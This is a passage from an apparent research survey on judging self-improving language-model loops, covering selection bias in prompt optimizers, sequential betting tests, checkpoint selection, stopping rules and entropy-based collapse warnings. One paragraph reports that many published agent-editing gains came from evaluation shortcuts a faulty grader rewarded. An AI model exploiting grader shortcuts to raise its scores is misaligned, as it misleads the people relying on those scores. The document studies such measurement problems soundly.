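| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while the instructions got slightly worse. A larger selection set removed most of the false gain on every dataset, but it required sixteen times as many evaluations and produced clearly better instructions only on TREC, where there was much room for improvement.

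When the starting instruction was already competent, there was even less room for real improvement. With Qwen3.5-4B on TREC and 16 selection tasks, the measured gain averaged 14.8 points over eight seeds, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 tasks, the figures were 6.0 and 4.6.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same bias in two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA rewrites a program's instructions after analyzing its failures. MIPROv2 writes a set of candidate instructions, then searches among them. Both return the candidate that scores highest on the validation tasks, which serve as the selection set here.

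| Optimizer and task | Measured gain, 16 tasks | Held-out gain, 16 tasks | Measured gain, 256 tasks | Held-out gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA figures are for a budget of 1,000 scored answers. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures are no reason to doubt them.

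The larger validation set doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC, where both versions chose from the same instructions. GEPA's real gain didn't grow much, probably because the smaller set required fewer answers to score each program and so let GEPA try more programs. Within a limit of 2,250 answers, GEPA built 91 programs with 16 validation tasks and only 9 with 256. The programs it returned gained 18.5 and 19.0 points on TREC, respectively.

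To avoid the bias, Hu and Tang score the starting version and the current one on 64 tasks that the loop has never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 20-round loop with 16 selection tasks already uses. In their 16-task runs, the loop's own scores overstated the total gain by 10.8 points on average, while the 64-task check had no average bias. But the check's typical error was 5.7 points, almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2. Detecting gains of a few points takes several hundred tasks. If someone uses the check to choose between versions, its tasks become a selection set too, and the bias returns.

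### Reusing the selection set

Most loops score every round on the same tasks, so if the current best version's score was inflated by luck, it stays inflated. In the pre-registered runs with 16 tasks, this inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20.

Reusing the same tasks may also protect a loop from bad changes, because a candidate has to beat the incumbent's lucky score, which works like a stricter acceptance threshold. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. With 16 tasks, the measured gains of changes accepted in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average. For changes accepted later, against an incumbent that had been selected on the same tasks, the average excess was only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicts for fresh tasks.

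Drawing new selection tasks every round removes the luck carried over from earlier rounds, but isn't necessarily better. In a small trial on TREC with 64 tasks and three seeds, the runs with new tasks accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and their held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Those runs also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, so the result is only weak evidence against drawing new tasks.

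### PACE and testing by betting

A stricter rule could accept a change only when luck is an unlikely explanation. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, does this with a betting game:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Give the incumbent and the candidate the same task, and skip it if both are right or both are wrong.
3. Otherwise, bet half the current wealth on the candidate. If only the candidate is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 0.5.
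4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

If the candidate is no better, each bet has at most an even chance of winning, and since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, the wealth doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then caps the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 at one in 20. This cap holds however often someone checks the total, so the test can stop early without losing its guarantee.

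| Wins | Losses | Final wealth | Reaches 20 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 17.1 | No |
| 8 | 0 | 25.6 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 14.4 | No |
| 12 | 2 | 32.4 | Yes |

The order of wins and losses can matter because the test stops once its value reaches 20. Ten wins and two losses normally fail, but they pass if the first eight results are all wins.

The fixed half stake works well for large gains but badly for small ones. In the long run, wealth grows only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. Suppose two versions disagree on 20% of tasks and the candidate wins 60% of those. The candidate's true gain is four points, but the wealth tends to shrink, so more tasks don't help. A stake of one-fifth would let the wealth grow, but would typically need about 150 disagreements, or 750 tasks.

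ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that edited their own prompts, using 40 problems to select changes and another 120 to check the accepted ones. An acceptance counted as false if the change didn't raise accuracy on the 120 problems. In one test on GSM8K, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, real improvement.

| Test on GSM8K | Accepted per run, greedy | False, greedy | Accepted per run, PACE |
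|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction to remove | 3.0 to 3.4 | 30% to 42% | 1.0, none false |
| No large gain available, random sampling | 13 to 21 | 72% to 100% | Fewer than 1 |

In the first experiment, PACE found the planted improvement every time and used about 18% fewer evaluations. In the second, greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. But the changes counted as "false" were often useless rather than harmful. Every change accepted for the 3-billion-parameter model counted as false, and its accuracy ended where it began. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE in both experiments.

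### Fewer false changes without better final results

In Hu and Tang's pre-registered study, none of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall when measured over whole runs. With 16 tasks, a rule that chose the winner on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance. A rule calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. An ordinary paired test at the 5% level lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of the gain on TREC because it rejected most of the real improvements along with the bad changes.

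The harm that PACE reported from greedy acceptance didn't replicate either. In early runs on Banking77, Hu and Tang saw a similar loss, 5.4 points over three seeds, but it shrank to 0.6 ± 0.7 points in the pre-registered runs.

These results don't directly refute PACE, because the pre-registered runs didn't test it. The two studies also shared only one task, GSM8K, and Hu and Tang's models didn't sample their answers at random. In exploratory runs, however, Hu and Tang tried a similar betting test that adjusted its stakes. On TREC with 16 tasks, it accepted no changes, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 tasks, it accepted one change per run and gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance.

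PACE looked better when single decisions were measured on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02. With 128 tasks, greedy decisions did slightly better, raising accuracy by an average of 0.50 points, compared with 0.43 for PACE. So PACE protects a loop mainly by leaving the prompt unchanged when the evidence is weak. That helps if no real improvement is available, but it gives up large gains if the starting prompt is poor and the first rewrites are good.

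In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that better changes were available to agents but hard to recognise. They had a model write 100 skill documents for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Keeping the best document for each task raised success by 3.3 to 3.4 points more than luck could explain. In a related test, they ran each of two documents once and chose between them based on the results, which picked the better document 49.7% of the time. A stricter threshold can't fix that, since it adds no information about which document is better.

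For most editing loops, a larger selection set with greedy acceptance therefore seems a better use of extra evaluations than a strict test on a small set. The strict test makes more sense when even a useless change is a burden, for instance because someone has to review and maintain it.

### What each guarantee covers

*PACE* acknowledges that its 5% limit applies to one candidate at a time and doesn't cover a whole run, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept about five. The limit also no longer holds if you choose the best of several candidates before the test or generate candidates from earlier results on the same tasks.

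Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a rule called REUSE that does. It tells the part of the loop that writes candidates only which one it accepted, if any, and never the scores. The candidates can then depend on the selection tasks only through the history of decisions. REUSE divides one error budget, α, among every history that could have occurred. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, one comparison gets

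α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

This gets strict quickly. With α = 5%, eight candidates per round and half of each share allocated to the acceptance test, a candidate needs 11 straight wins in round 1. In round 100, after three acceptances, it needs 53.

The researchers tested REUSE on a loop that modified a program for predicting forest types, with 200 rounds and 30 seeds. These are the results with 2,000 selection tasks.

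| Rule | Accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Paired test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% divided among all planned tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE made no false acceptances and greedy acceptance made 75, but both reached the same final gain. It is unclear why REUSE did so much better than the third rule, because if it tests all eight candidates, its threshold after the first acceptance is stricter than the third rule's. REUSE may have used development data to pick one candidate per round before testing, an option the paper describes. Few language-model loops have 2,000 selection tasks, and with 64, REUSE could accept very few changes after the first rounds.

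| Method | What it limits | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test at 5% | False acceptance of one candidate on a fixed number of fresh tasks | Best-of-several selection, many rounds, reused tasks |
| PACE | The same, with freedom to stop at any point | The same |
| 5% divided among all planned tests | Any false acceptance in the run | Candidates adapted to the selection tasks |
| REUSE | Any false acceptance in the run, even on reused tasks | Small real gains, which it tends to reject |
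| Check on 64 untouched tasks | Average bias in the total gain | Which changes helped |

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines sequential testing with a single error budget, giving each new edit a smaller share, but doesn't prove that the combination is safe when the agent adapts its proposals. A betting test can also be used to decide when to end the whole loop.

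### Faulty graders and lucky runs

All of these methods assume the grader is sound. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains reported for agent-editing methods and found that many came from evaluation shortcuts, such as an answer format that the grader happened to require. Adding one sentence to the original prompt recovered a median of 90% of the gain. When they repaired the evaluations that allowed shortcuts and rescored the same systems, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Testing on untouched tasks won't expose a shortcut if the same faulty grader scores them.

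A good final version also doesn't show that the loop would produce another. Zeng and colleagues separate the variance of repeated evaluations of one version, σ², from the variance in quality between independent runs of the loop, τ². Detecting a true difference of D between two methods with 80% power takes about

2 × (2.8 / D)² × (σ² + τ²)

runs of each. With a combined standard deviation of 4.1 points and a difference of 3.4, the median lead in the papers they surveyed, that is 23 runs. Someone who only wants to deploy one version can ignore τ.

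Few studies test repeated runs of the full loop on held-out tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% evaluated the result on tasks not used for selection, and 22% did so for at least two reruns of the full loop. In a random sample coded by hand, the shares were 45% and 14%.

### A null comparison for self-training

Models in a retraining loop can also appear to gain or lose abilities by chance. To measure how often this happens, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B the same evaluations as models that had gone through three rounds of self-training. Any change in the frozen copy's scores had to be measurement error.

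With one answer per problem on 200 MATH problems, the frozen model seemed to learn six problems and forget nine. The main cause was that the server processed requests in batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Sending requests one at a time cut changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Random sampling wasn't a cause, because the model always took its most probable token. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 sampled answers worked better, leaving one apparent loss and no apparent gains.

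Claims that a model has learned to solve new problems need the same check. The frozen model failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 AIME problems, but in a second evaluation it solved seven of them at least once. A common definition would count this as a 28% expansion of the model's abilities, even though it wasn't trained between the two evaluations.

Xu and colleagues replaced this measure with a separate statistical test for each problem, using 1,408 answers per problem pooled from 11 evaluations of the untrained model. They corrected for multiple tests to limit the expected share of findings that were false. The test detected no improvements in the 11 frozen comparisons. They then applied it to 60 AIME problems after different kinds of training, including training on a stronger model's answers. The last column covers the 22 problems that the original model had solved at most five times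 in 1,408 attempts.

| Source of training answers | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems improved | Improved among the 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, majority vote, three seeds | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers, answer key | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Stronger model, three seeds | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |

Self-training produced real improvements, but almost all were on problems the model could already solve fairly often. The three majority-vote runs differed only in their random seed, yet one got worse, so a single run can't show whether a self-training loop like this works.

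Some of the losses were also real. On 1,163 problems chosen to be near the edge of the model's ability, training with an answer key raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 problems it had solved before. By the same measure, a frozen model lost 8. Losses would be rarer on ordinary problems.

Output length can distort these counts. In one comparison, training on the stronger model's long answers raised the share of outputs that hit the length limit from 16.5% to 65.3%, which made the most effective method appear to be the most harmful.

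### Choosing checkpoints in a retraining loop

Picking the best of several saved checkpoints is subject to the same winner's curse. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured it in 75 ordinary fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They split the test problems in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used for selection and 0.05 points better on the other half.

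In 60 of the maths runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 310 improved the chosen checkpoint by 0.32 points, but it still wasn't measurably better than the last checkpoint. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 points worse than the last one.

These runs trained once on fixed data, and a run's best and worst checkpoints typically differed by only 3.5 points. Accuracy can fall much further in a retraining loop. Wang and colleagues' in-house loop lost 14 points between rounds 4 and 15, a drop that would be easy to detect with a few hundred held-out problems. But its accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between rounds 3 and 4, which is too small a difference to detect reliably with a selection set of ordinary size. Selecting a round by held-out accuracy can therefore keep a loop from returning a badly degraded model, but it can't identify the exact round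 where accuracy peaked.

Retraining loops also have fewer versions to choose from than most editing loops, and neighbouring checkpoints tend to make the same mistakes, so luck inflates the best score less. That advantage shrinks if the selected checkpoint becomes the starting point for the next round, because selection errors can then carry over from round to round, as in an editing loop.

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the uncertainty and rewards in the training logs to choose checkpoints, without validation tasks. That would be risky with majority-vote rewards, which rise sharply just as the model collapses.

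## Stopping when new rounds bring no new data

A loop can also stop when its newest training data looks like the data from the round before. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a rule that needs no labelled held-out set. In their tests, it returned checkpoints almost as good as those chosen by validation accuracy, in about a third fewer rounds. But the rule only measures how unfamiliar the new text is, not whether it is useful.

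### Learnable information gain

After each round, the method fine-tunes a small language model, the proxy, on that round's questions and answers. The proxy is Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters. It starts from the same pretrained weights every time and makes one pass over the data. It then gives any text x a cost, the negative log-likelihood per token:

ℓ(x) = −(1/|x|) × Σ log M_(t−1)(x_k | earlier tokens).

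Here |x| is the number of tokens and M_(t−1) is the proxy trained on round t−1. Text that resembles the previous round's data has a low cost. The learnable information gain of round t is

C_t = (average ℓ over round t's data) − (average ℓ over round t−1's data).

If the proxy fits the previous round exactly, this equals

C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) + H(p_t) − H(p_(t−1)),

where p_t is the distribution of round t's text and H is its entropy per token. The KL term measures how far the data has moved, and the entropy terms measure whether it has become more or less varied.

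Suppose every text is a single token, either A or B.

| Previous round (A/B) | New round (A/B) | Cost of old data | Cost of new data | Gain | KL | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 70/30 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 70/30 | 90/10 | 0.61 | 0.44 | −0.17 | 0.12 | −0.29 |
| 50/50 | 100/0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

In the last row, B has disappeared, but the gain is zero because the loss of variety cancels the change in the data. A gain near zero can therefore mean either that the data stayed the same or that it narrowed. This ambiguity matters little for a stopping rule, since both are reasons to stop.

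If two rounds have the same distribution, the gain is zero even when the proxy fits badly, because its errors appear in both averages and cancel. A small bias may remain, since the proxy has trained only on the old texts. Training it for only one pass should keep that bias low.

The rule is to stop once the gain has been below a tenth of its first-round value for two consecutive rounds. If the gains are 0.50, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.03, the threshold is 0.05, so round 3 is the first below it and the loop ends after round 4. The first gain is also a difference, so computing it requires a batch of data from before round 1.

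The gain tends to shrink because whatever is new in one round becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wang and colleagues prove that it shrinks, but only by assuming that successive rounds differ less and less and that the change in entropy doesn't grow. Those assumptions are plausible for a closed loop, but they already include most of the conclusion.

They also argue that training past this point amounts to self-distillation. Their loop samples at a reduced temperature, excludes the least likely tokens and filters the answers, so each further round slightly narrows the model's outputs.

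### Stopping by the gain or by accuracy

Wang and colleagues computed the gain during their six 15-round runs on MATH but didn't use it to stop the runs. They then compared the checkpoints that different stopping rules would have returned. Validation stopping ends a run when held-out accuracy hasn't improved for two rounds and returns the best checkpoint so far. The table gives test accuracy, with the chosen round in brackets.

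| Method | Round 15 | Stopping by the gain | Validation stopping | Best checkpoint on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house loop | 28.93 | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) |
| STaR | 36.37 | 44.87 (6) | 45.18 (8) | 45.43 (9) |
| SPIN | 37.41 | 46.61 (6) | 47.55 (7) | 47.55 (7) |
| Absolute Zero | 41.58 | 47.22 (7) | 48.11 (8) | 48.27 (9) |
| R-Zero | 44.32 | 47.86 (8) | 48.62 (10) | 48.74 (9) |
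| R-Diverse | 45.47 | 48.36 (7) | 49.58 (9) | 49.91 (8) |
| Average | 39.01 | 46.32 | 47.01 | 47.15 |

The gain first fell below its threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Using this threshold to decide when to stop gave an average accuracy of 46.32, compared with 39.01 at round 15, and came within 0.83 points of the best checkpoint. Most of the improvement is due to round 15 being a poor place to stop.

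Validation stopping is the fairer comparison, and it matched or beat stopping on the gain for every method, scoring 0.69 points higher on average. But it had to run two rounds past its chosen checkpoint, or about 9.7 rounds in all, while the gain stopped the loops after 6.3. Someone with labelled validation questions should probably use them. Without labels, stopping on the gain is worth the loss of 0.7 points.

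Stopping after a fixed number of rounds might work nearly as well as the rule. The rule stopped five of the six runs between rounds 6 and 8, so always stopping at round 6 or 7 would have given similar results for those five. Wang and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

Five of the methods also improved after the rule would have stopped them. R-Diverse gained 1.55 points in the next round. Some of this may be luck, but a model can also keep learning from familiar material that it hasn't mastered.

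The timing was similar in the other settings tested. The alarm came one round before the peak for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and for Qwen3-4B on the MBPP coding tasks. Using OPT-125M as the proxy didn't change when the alarm came. With only a quarter of each round's data, 78% of resampling trials stopped at the same round as the full data, and none was more than two rounds off. Equalising text lengths and standardising the formatting gave the same stopping round in 93% of trials, so the gain wasn't mainly a measure of length or layout.

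### Reweighting and outside data

The full method, ATRI (Adaptive Training Regulation via Information-gain), also uses the proxy within each round. It gives every question and answer a weight equal to the amount by which its proxy value exceeds the previous round's average, or zero if the value is lower. The weight multiplies the GRPO advantage. If the average is 1.5, an answer with a value of 1.9 gets a weight of 0.4, and one with a value of 1.4 has no effect on training.

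Stopping mattered about twice as much as reweighting. These are averages over seven maths benchmarks, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Stopping and reweighting | 53.55 |
| Stopping only | 52.49 |
| Reweighting only | 51.27 |
| Neither | 50.18 |

The version with neither still beat R-Zero, which scored 48.94 in the same paper and has a very similar design. Some of ATRI's 4.6-point lead over R-Zero must therefore come from something else.

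Varying the threshold between 5% and 20% of the first gain made little difference. The full method scored 53.18 at 5%, 53.55 at 10% and 53.21 at 20%, and repeated runs varied by up to 0.4 points. At 30% it stopped too early and scored 52.46. A smaller proxy with 70 million parameters lowered the score to 52.73, while one with 410 million raised it by only 0.07.

The proxy added 2.2% to the computation in each round for an eight-billion-parameter model. It took about 0.35 GPU-hours per round regardless of the main model's size, so its share of the computation fell from about 4% at four billion parameters to 1.3% at 14 billion.

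When the gains stop, the loop can continue with questions from an outside source. To choose them, ATRI trains one proxy model on the answers marked correct in the last round and another on those marked wrong. A candidate question's score is its loss under the first proxy minus its loss under the second. For example, losses of 2.0 and 1.6 give a score of 0.4, which means the candidate looks more like the model's failures than its successes. ATRI keeps such a candidate if it is also unfamiliar compared with the previous round.

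Wang and colleagues drew candidate problems from public maths collections, discarded the published solutions and had the model write and check its own. This phase raised the average from 53.55 to 55.67. For the same number of added samples, choosing them by the failure-based score worked better than choosing them at random, by difficulty, by R-Diverse's criterion or by unfamiliarity alone. Also requiring samples to be unfamiliar helped when the loop added at least 1,500 of them.

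However, the marks come from majority votes. When the majority is wrong, the proxy for failures is trained on correct answers, and selection may then avoid material the model needs.

### Variety and entropy as warning signals

In Wang and colleagues' main run, four signals that take less compute than the gain did not predict the drop in accuracy. These were the variation in rewards, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, the share of distinct word sequences, and self-BLEU, which measures how much the generated texts overlap. All four fluctuated while accuracy rose and fell. The gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

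This was only one run, and its path entropy, which measures variety in reasoning rather than wording, had already started to fall by the time accuracy peaked. A model can vary its wording while repeating the same method, so counting phrases may miss this decline. Measuring path entropy takes more work because it requires sampling several solutions per problem and grouping them by approach.

Other researchers have found entropy more useful. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to reinforcement-learning runs,

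R = −a × e^H + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. Performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its limit, b − a, when entropy is zero. By this formula, a model whose entropy has dropped from 0.40 to 0.10 has already made 79% of its possible gain.

The relationship between entropy and accuracy doesn't hold in general. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy near its starting level during training. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run in which entropy collapsed. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on instruction following and close to zero on most of the maths tests. An entropy threshold chosen on one task is therefore unlikely to work on another.

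In agent training, a drop in the spread of rewards has sometimes given early warning of a collapse in the average reward. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to play simple games. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a slippery grid, the standard deviation of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, both fell near step 10, so there was no warning.

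A smaller spread can also be a sign of success. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 95%, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward falls from 0.50 to 0.22. In Frozen Lake, performance was near its best when the spread dropped. A sudden jump in the size of the updates was a clearer sign of trouble, but the models rarely recovered after it.

Falling entropy can show that an agent has stopped exploring. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. But training can fail even when entropy holds steady. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found agents whose reasoning varied from sample to sample but hardly depended on the question, a failure they call template collapse.

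One way to detect reasoning that ignores the question is to compute how probable the model finds each piece of reasoning under every question in the batch, then count how often the most probable match is the question that prompted it. With 64 questions, reasoning that ignores the question would match 1.6% of the time. This measure fell before performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, a related measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The 0.39 correlation is only moderate, but the check needs no labels or second model.

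It looks especially suitable for majority-vote training because it could detect a collapse like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw, in which entropy was high but nearly every answer was the same.

The case for entropy as an early warning is strongest in loops without a verifier. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained small models on stories they had written. Zhang mainly defined the warning as entropy falling below half its starting value, and collapse as perplexity rising permanently above five times its lowest value. In all five runs, the warning came before collapse, by a median of two generations.

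That definition of collapse is very late, as Zhang's larger test with GPT-2 shows. Lower perplexity means better predictions of real text.

| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity | Entropy with 10% real data | Perplexity with 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
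| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without real data, entropy first fell below half its starting value at generation 4, three generations before collapse by Zhang's definition. But perplexity had already more than doubled from its low by then, so tracking perplexity would have given a warning just as early. With 10% real data, entropy fell below half at generation 2, yet the model never collapsed. Entropy began to fall while perplexity was still improving, but it also falls in successful training, so a fall alone isn't enough to predict collapse.

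*No Model Required* (2026) measures the entropy rate of the generated text and uses it to filter the training data. This needs no scoring model, but entropy rate still measures the text's variety rather than its correctness.

### Unfamiliar text that teaches nothing

Despite its name, learnable information gain doesn't distinguish learnable data from noise. Suppose a loop starts to produce random digits. The proxy's loss would stay at about 2.3 per digit, the natural log of 10, however long it trained on them. The digits would look very new compared with ordinary solutions, so the gain would be high.

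An earlier position paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), does make this distinction. It estimates learnable content by taking the model's loss on each token when it first sees it, subtracting its loss on that token after training, and summing the differences. Random digits score about zero because training doesn't make them easier to predict. In self-play on coding tasks, this measure fluctuated sharply from round to round, so it may be harder to use in a stopping rule. Liu, Qi and colleagues also caution that learnable information may not help with the task. For example, a loop could fill its data with a regular but pointless style of writing.

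These loops can produce noise. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which a model's outputs become so random that the learning signal is lost. The collapse into nearly random text that Shafayat and colleagues reported would probably raise the gain too. The rule reacts only to low values, so it would let such a run continue when stopping mattered most. A sudden rise in the gain without new outside data should therefore also count as a warning.

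Repetition can also look new, because the proxy compares each round only with the previous one. If a loop alternates between algebra and geometry, each round differs from the last even if it repeats the questions from two rounds earlier. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found a similar pattern in self-play, where the penalty for repetition within a batch fell over the rounds while new questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds.

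Their remedy translates the questions into short programs and compares each new one with all earlier ones, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as a repeat of one about cars and wheels. Wang and colleagues' proxy uses only the wording, and their tests of length and formatting don't cover rewording. Training the proxy on several past rounds might catch the alternation, but it wouldn't catch old problems that have been reworded.

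Deliberately changing the task causes a similar error. Wang and colleagues switched one run from MATH to MBPP and kept the proxy from the last MATH round. The coding data kept looking new, so the alarm came at round 8, two rounds after the peak. Refitting the proxy on the first MBPP round moved the alarm to round 5, one round before the peak.

No other group appears to have reproduced the stopping result. The six runs in the main comparison use the same base model and dataset, and all of them eventually got worse, so they can't show how often the rule would stop a loop that would have kept improving. Khalid and colleagues' architecture loop, which improved until about cycle 18, would be a good test.

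## Stopping when measured gains run out, and choosing which version to return

Anyone with labelled tasks can use a loop's scores on them, instead of the novelty of its training text, to decide when to stop. Simple rules based on scores catch a long decline well enough, but they can stop at the wrong time when a loop improves slowly or in bursts. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, built a statistical test that checks whether new candidates are still good enough to justify another round. In their editing loops, it saved between 48% and 93% of the tokens and changed test accuracy by at most 1.6 points. They did not try it on a retraining loop.

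### Fixed budgets and patience

Most loops run for a preset number of rounds, but no single number suits them all. Wang and colleagues' six runs peaked anywhere from round 4 to round 9. R-Diverse peaked at round 8, when their in-house loop was already well into its decline. Ten rounds would have been too many for all six, but Khalid and colleagues' architecture loop had made only 42% of its eventual gain by cycle 10.

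Fixed budgets also tend to be too large. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several self-improvement methods a set of physics textbooks to learn from. The loops whose progress they tracked levelled off well before the compute budget ran out.

The usual alternative is patience, which means stopping after a set number of rounds without a new best score and returning the best version so far. Wang and colleagues tested validation stopping with a patience of two rounds, and it did well because accuracy in their runs fell far after the peak.

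Patience can let the loop run too long on a plateau. Suppose performance is flat and each score is an independent draw. After the first score, the chance that three more rounds set no new best is only 25%, so chance alone usually extends a useless loop. After ten scores, the chance of no new best in three more rounds is 77%.

A patience rule can also end a loop too early when good proposals are rare. If one proposal in ten is a real improvement, there is a 73% chance that three in a row will include no real improvement.

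Simulating a stopping rule on old logs can make it look better than it is. Lin replayed the 7B training chains with a rule that stopped a campaign after three consecutive declines of more than two points each. The simulated rule scored 34.2%, while the early stopping that Lin deployed scored 22.2%. Lin attributes the difference to performance lost when a rule runs live, but the simulated figure is the highest pass rate seen before the stop, which is a single noisy measurement, while the live figure is the score at the end of the chain. The average peak within a campaign was 34.3%, so the simulation mostly reported the peaks.

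### A minimum gain over several rounds

A third kind of rule stops when the total improvement over a window of rounds is too small. Khalid and colleagues propose stopping their architecture loop when mean accuracy improves by less than half a point across three consecutive cycles and the share of networks above the 40% threshold has settled within its confidence interval. They applied this rule only in hindsight, and estimate that it would have stopped the run at cycle 18 or 19 and saved about 18% of the compute.

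The 18% is four cycles out of 22. The real saving would probably be larger, because later cycles trained on more data and, from cycle 11 on, generated as many programs as it took to find about 30 new designs. The whole run took an estimated 90 to 266 GPU-hours on a consumer graphics card.

Stopping at cycle 18 would also have returned a better model, because the loop was already in decline by cycle 22.

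It is less clear that the rule would have triggered a stop at cycle 18. Mean accuracy rose by 3.6 points between cycles 15 and 18, so a window covering cycles 16, 17 and 18 would show a gain below half a point only if nearly all of that rise came in cycle 16. If the window starts at cycle 15, the rule could not have triggered a stop at cycle 18.

The slow start is a bigger problem, because mean accuracy rose by less than half a point per cycle over the first five cycles. If the rule compares each cycle with the one before, three such cycles in a row would have ended the run before it had made most of its gain. The condition about the 40% threshold might not have prevented this, because the share of networks above the threshold was still below 7% in cycle 5, and the confidence interval for cycle 1 extends past 10%.

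Measuring the total gain over the window is safer, but half a point is still a very small threshold. Judging by the interval for the whole run, the mean of a single cycle is probably uncertain by a point or two. The threshold should be above this noise, and checking should start only after the loop has made one clear gain.

### Testing the candidates instead of the incumbent

When an editing loop keeps only improvements, the current version's score stays flat after a failed candidate, whether that candidate narrowly missed or broke everything. Yin and colleagues instead use the paired results that the loop already collects when deciding whether to accept a candidate. They apply a betting test, which ZayxShawn used to judge a single candidate, to decide whether the loop should continue.

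In round t, each of the n tasks gets the usual paired score X: +1 for a win by the candidate, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The user picks ε, the smallest expected gain worth another round. A wealth process that starts in round s has the value

W = product, over all rounds from s to t and all n tasks, of [1 + λ(ε − X)],

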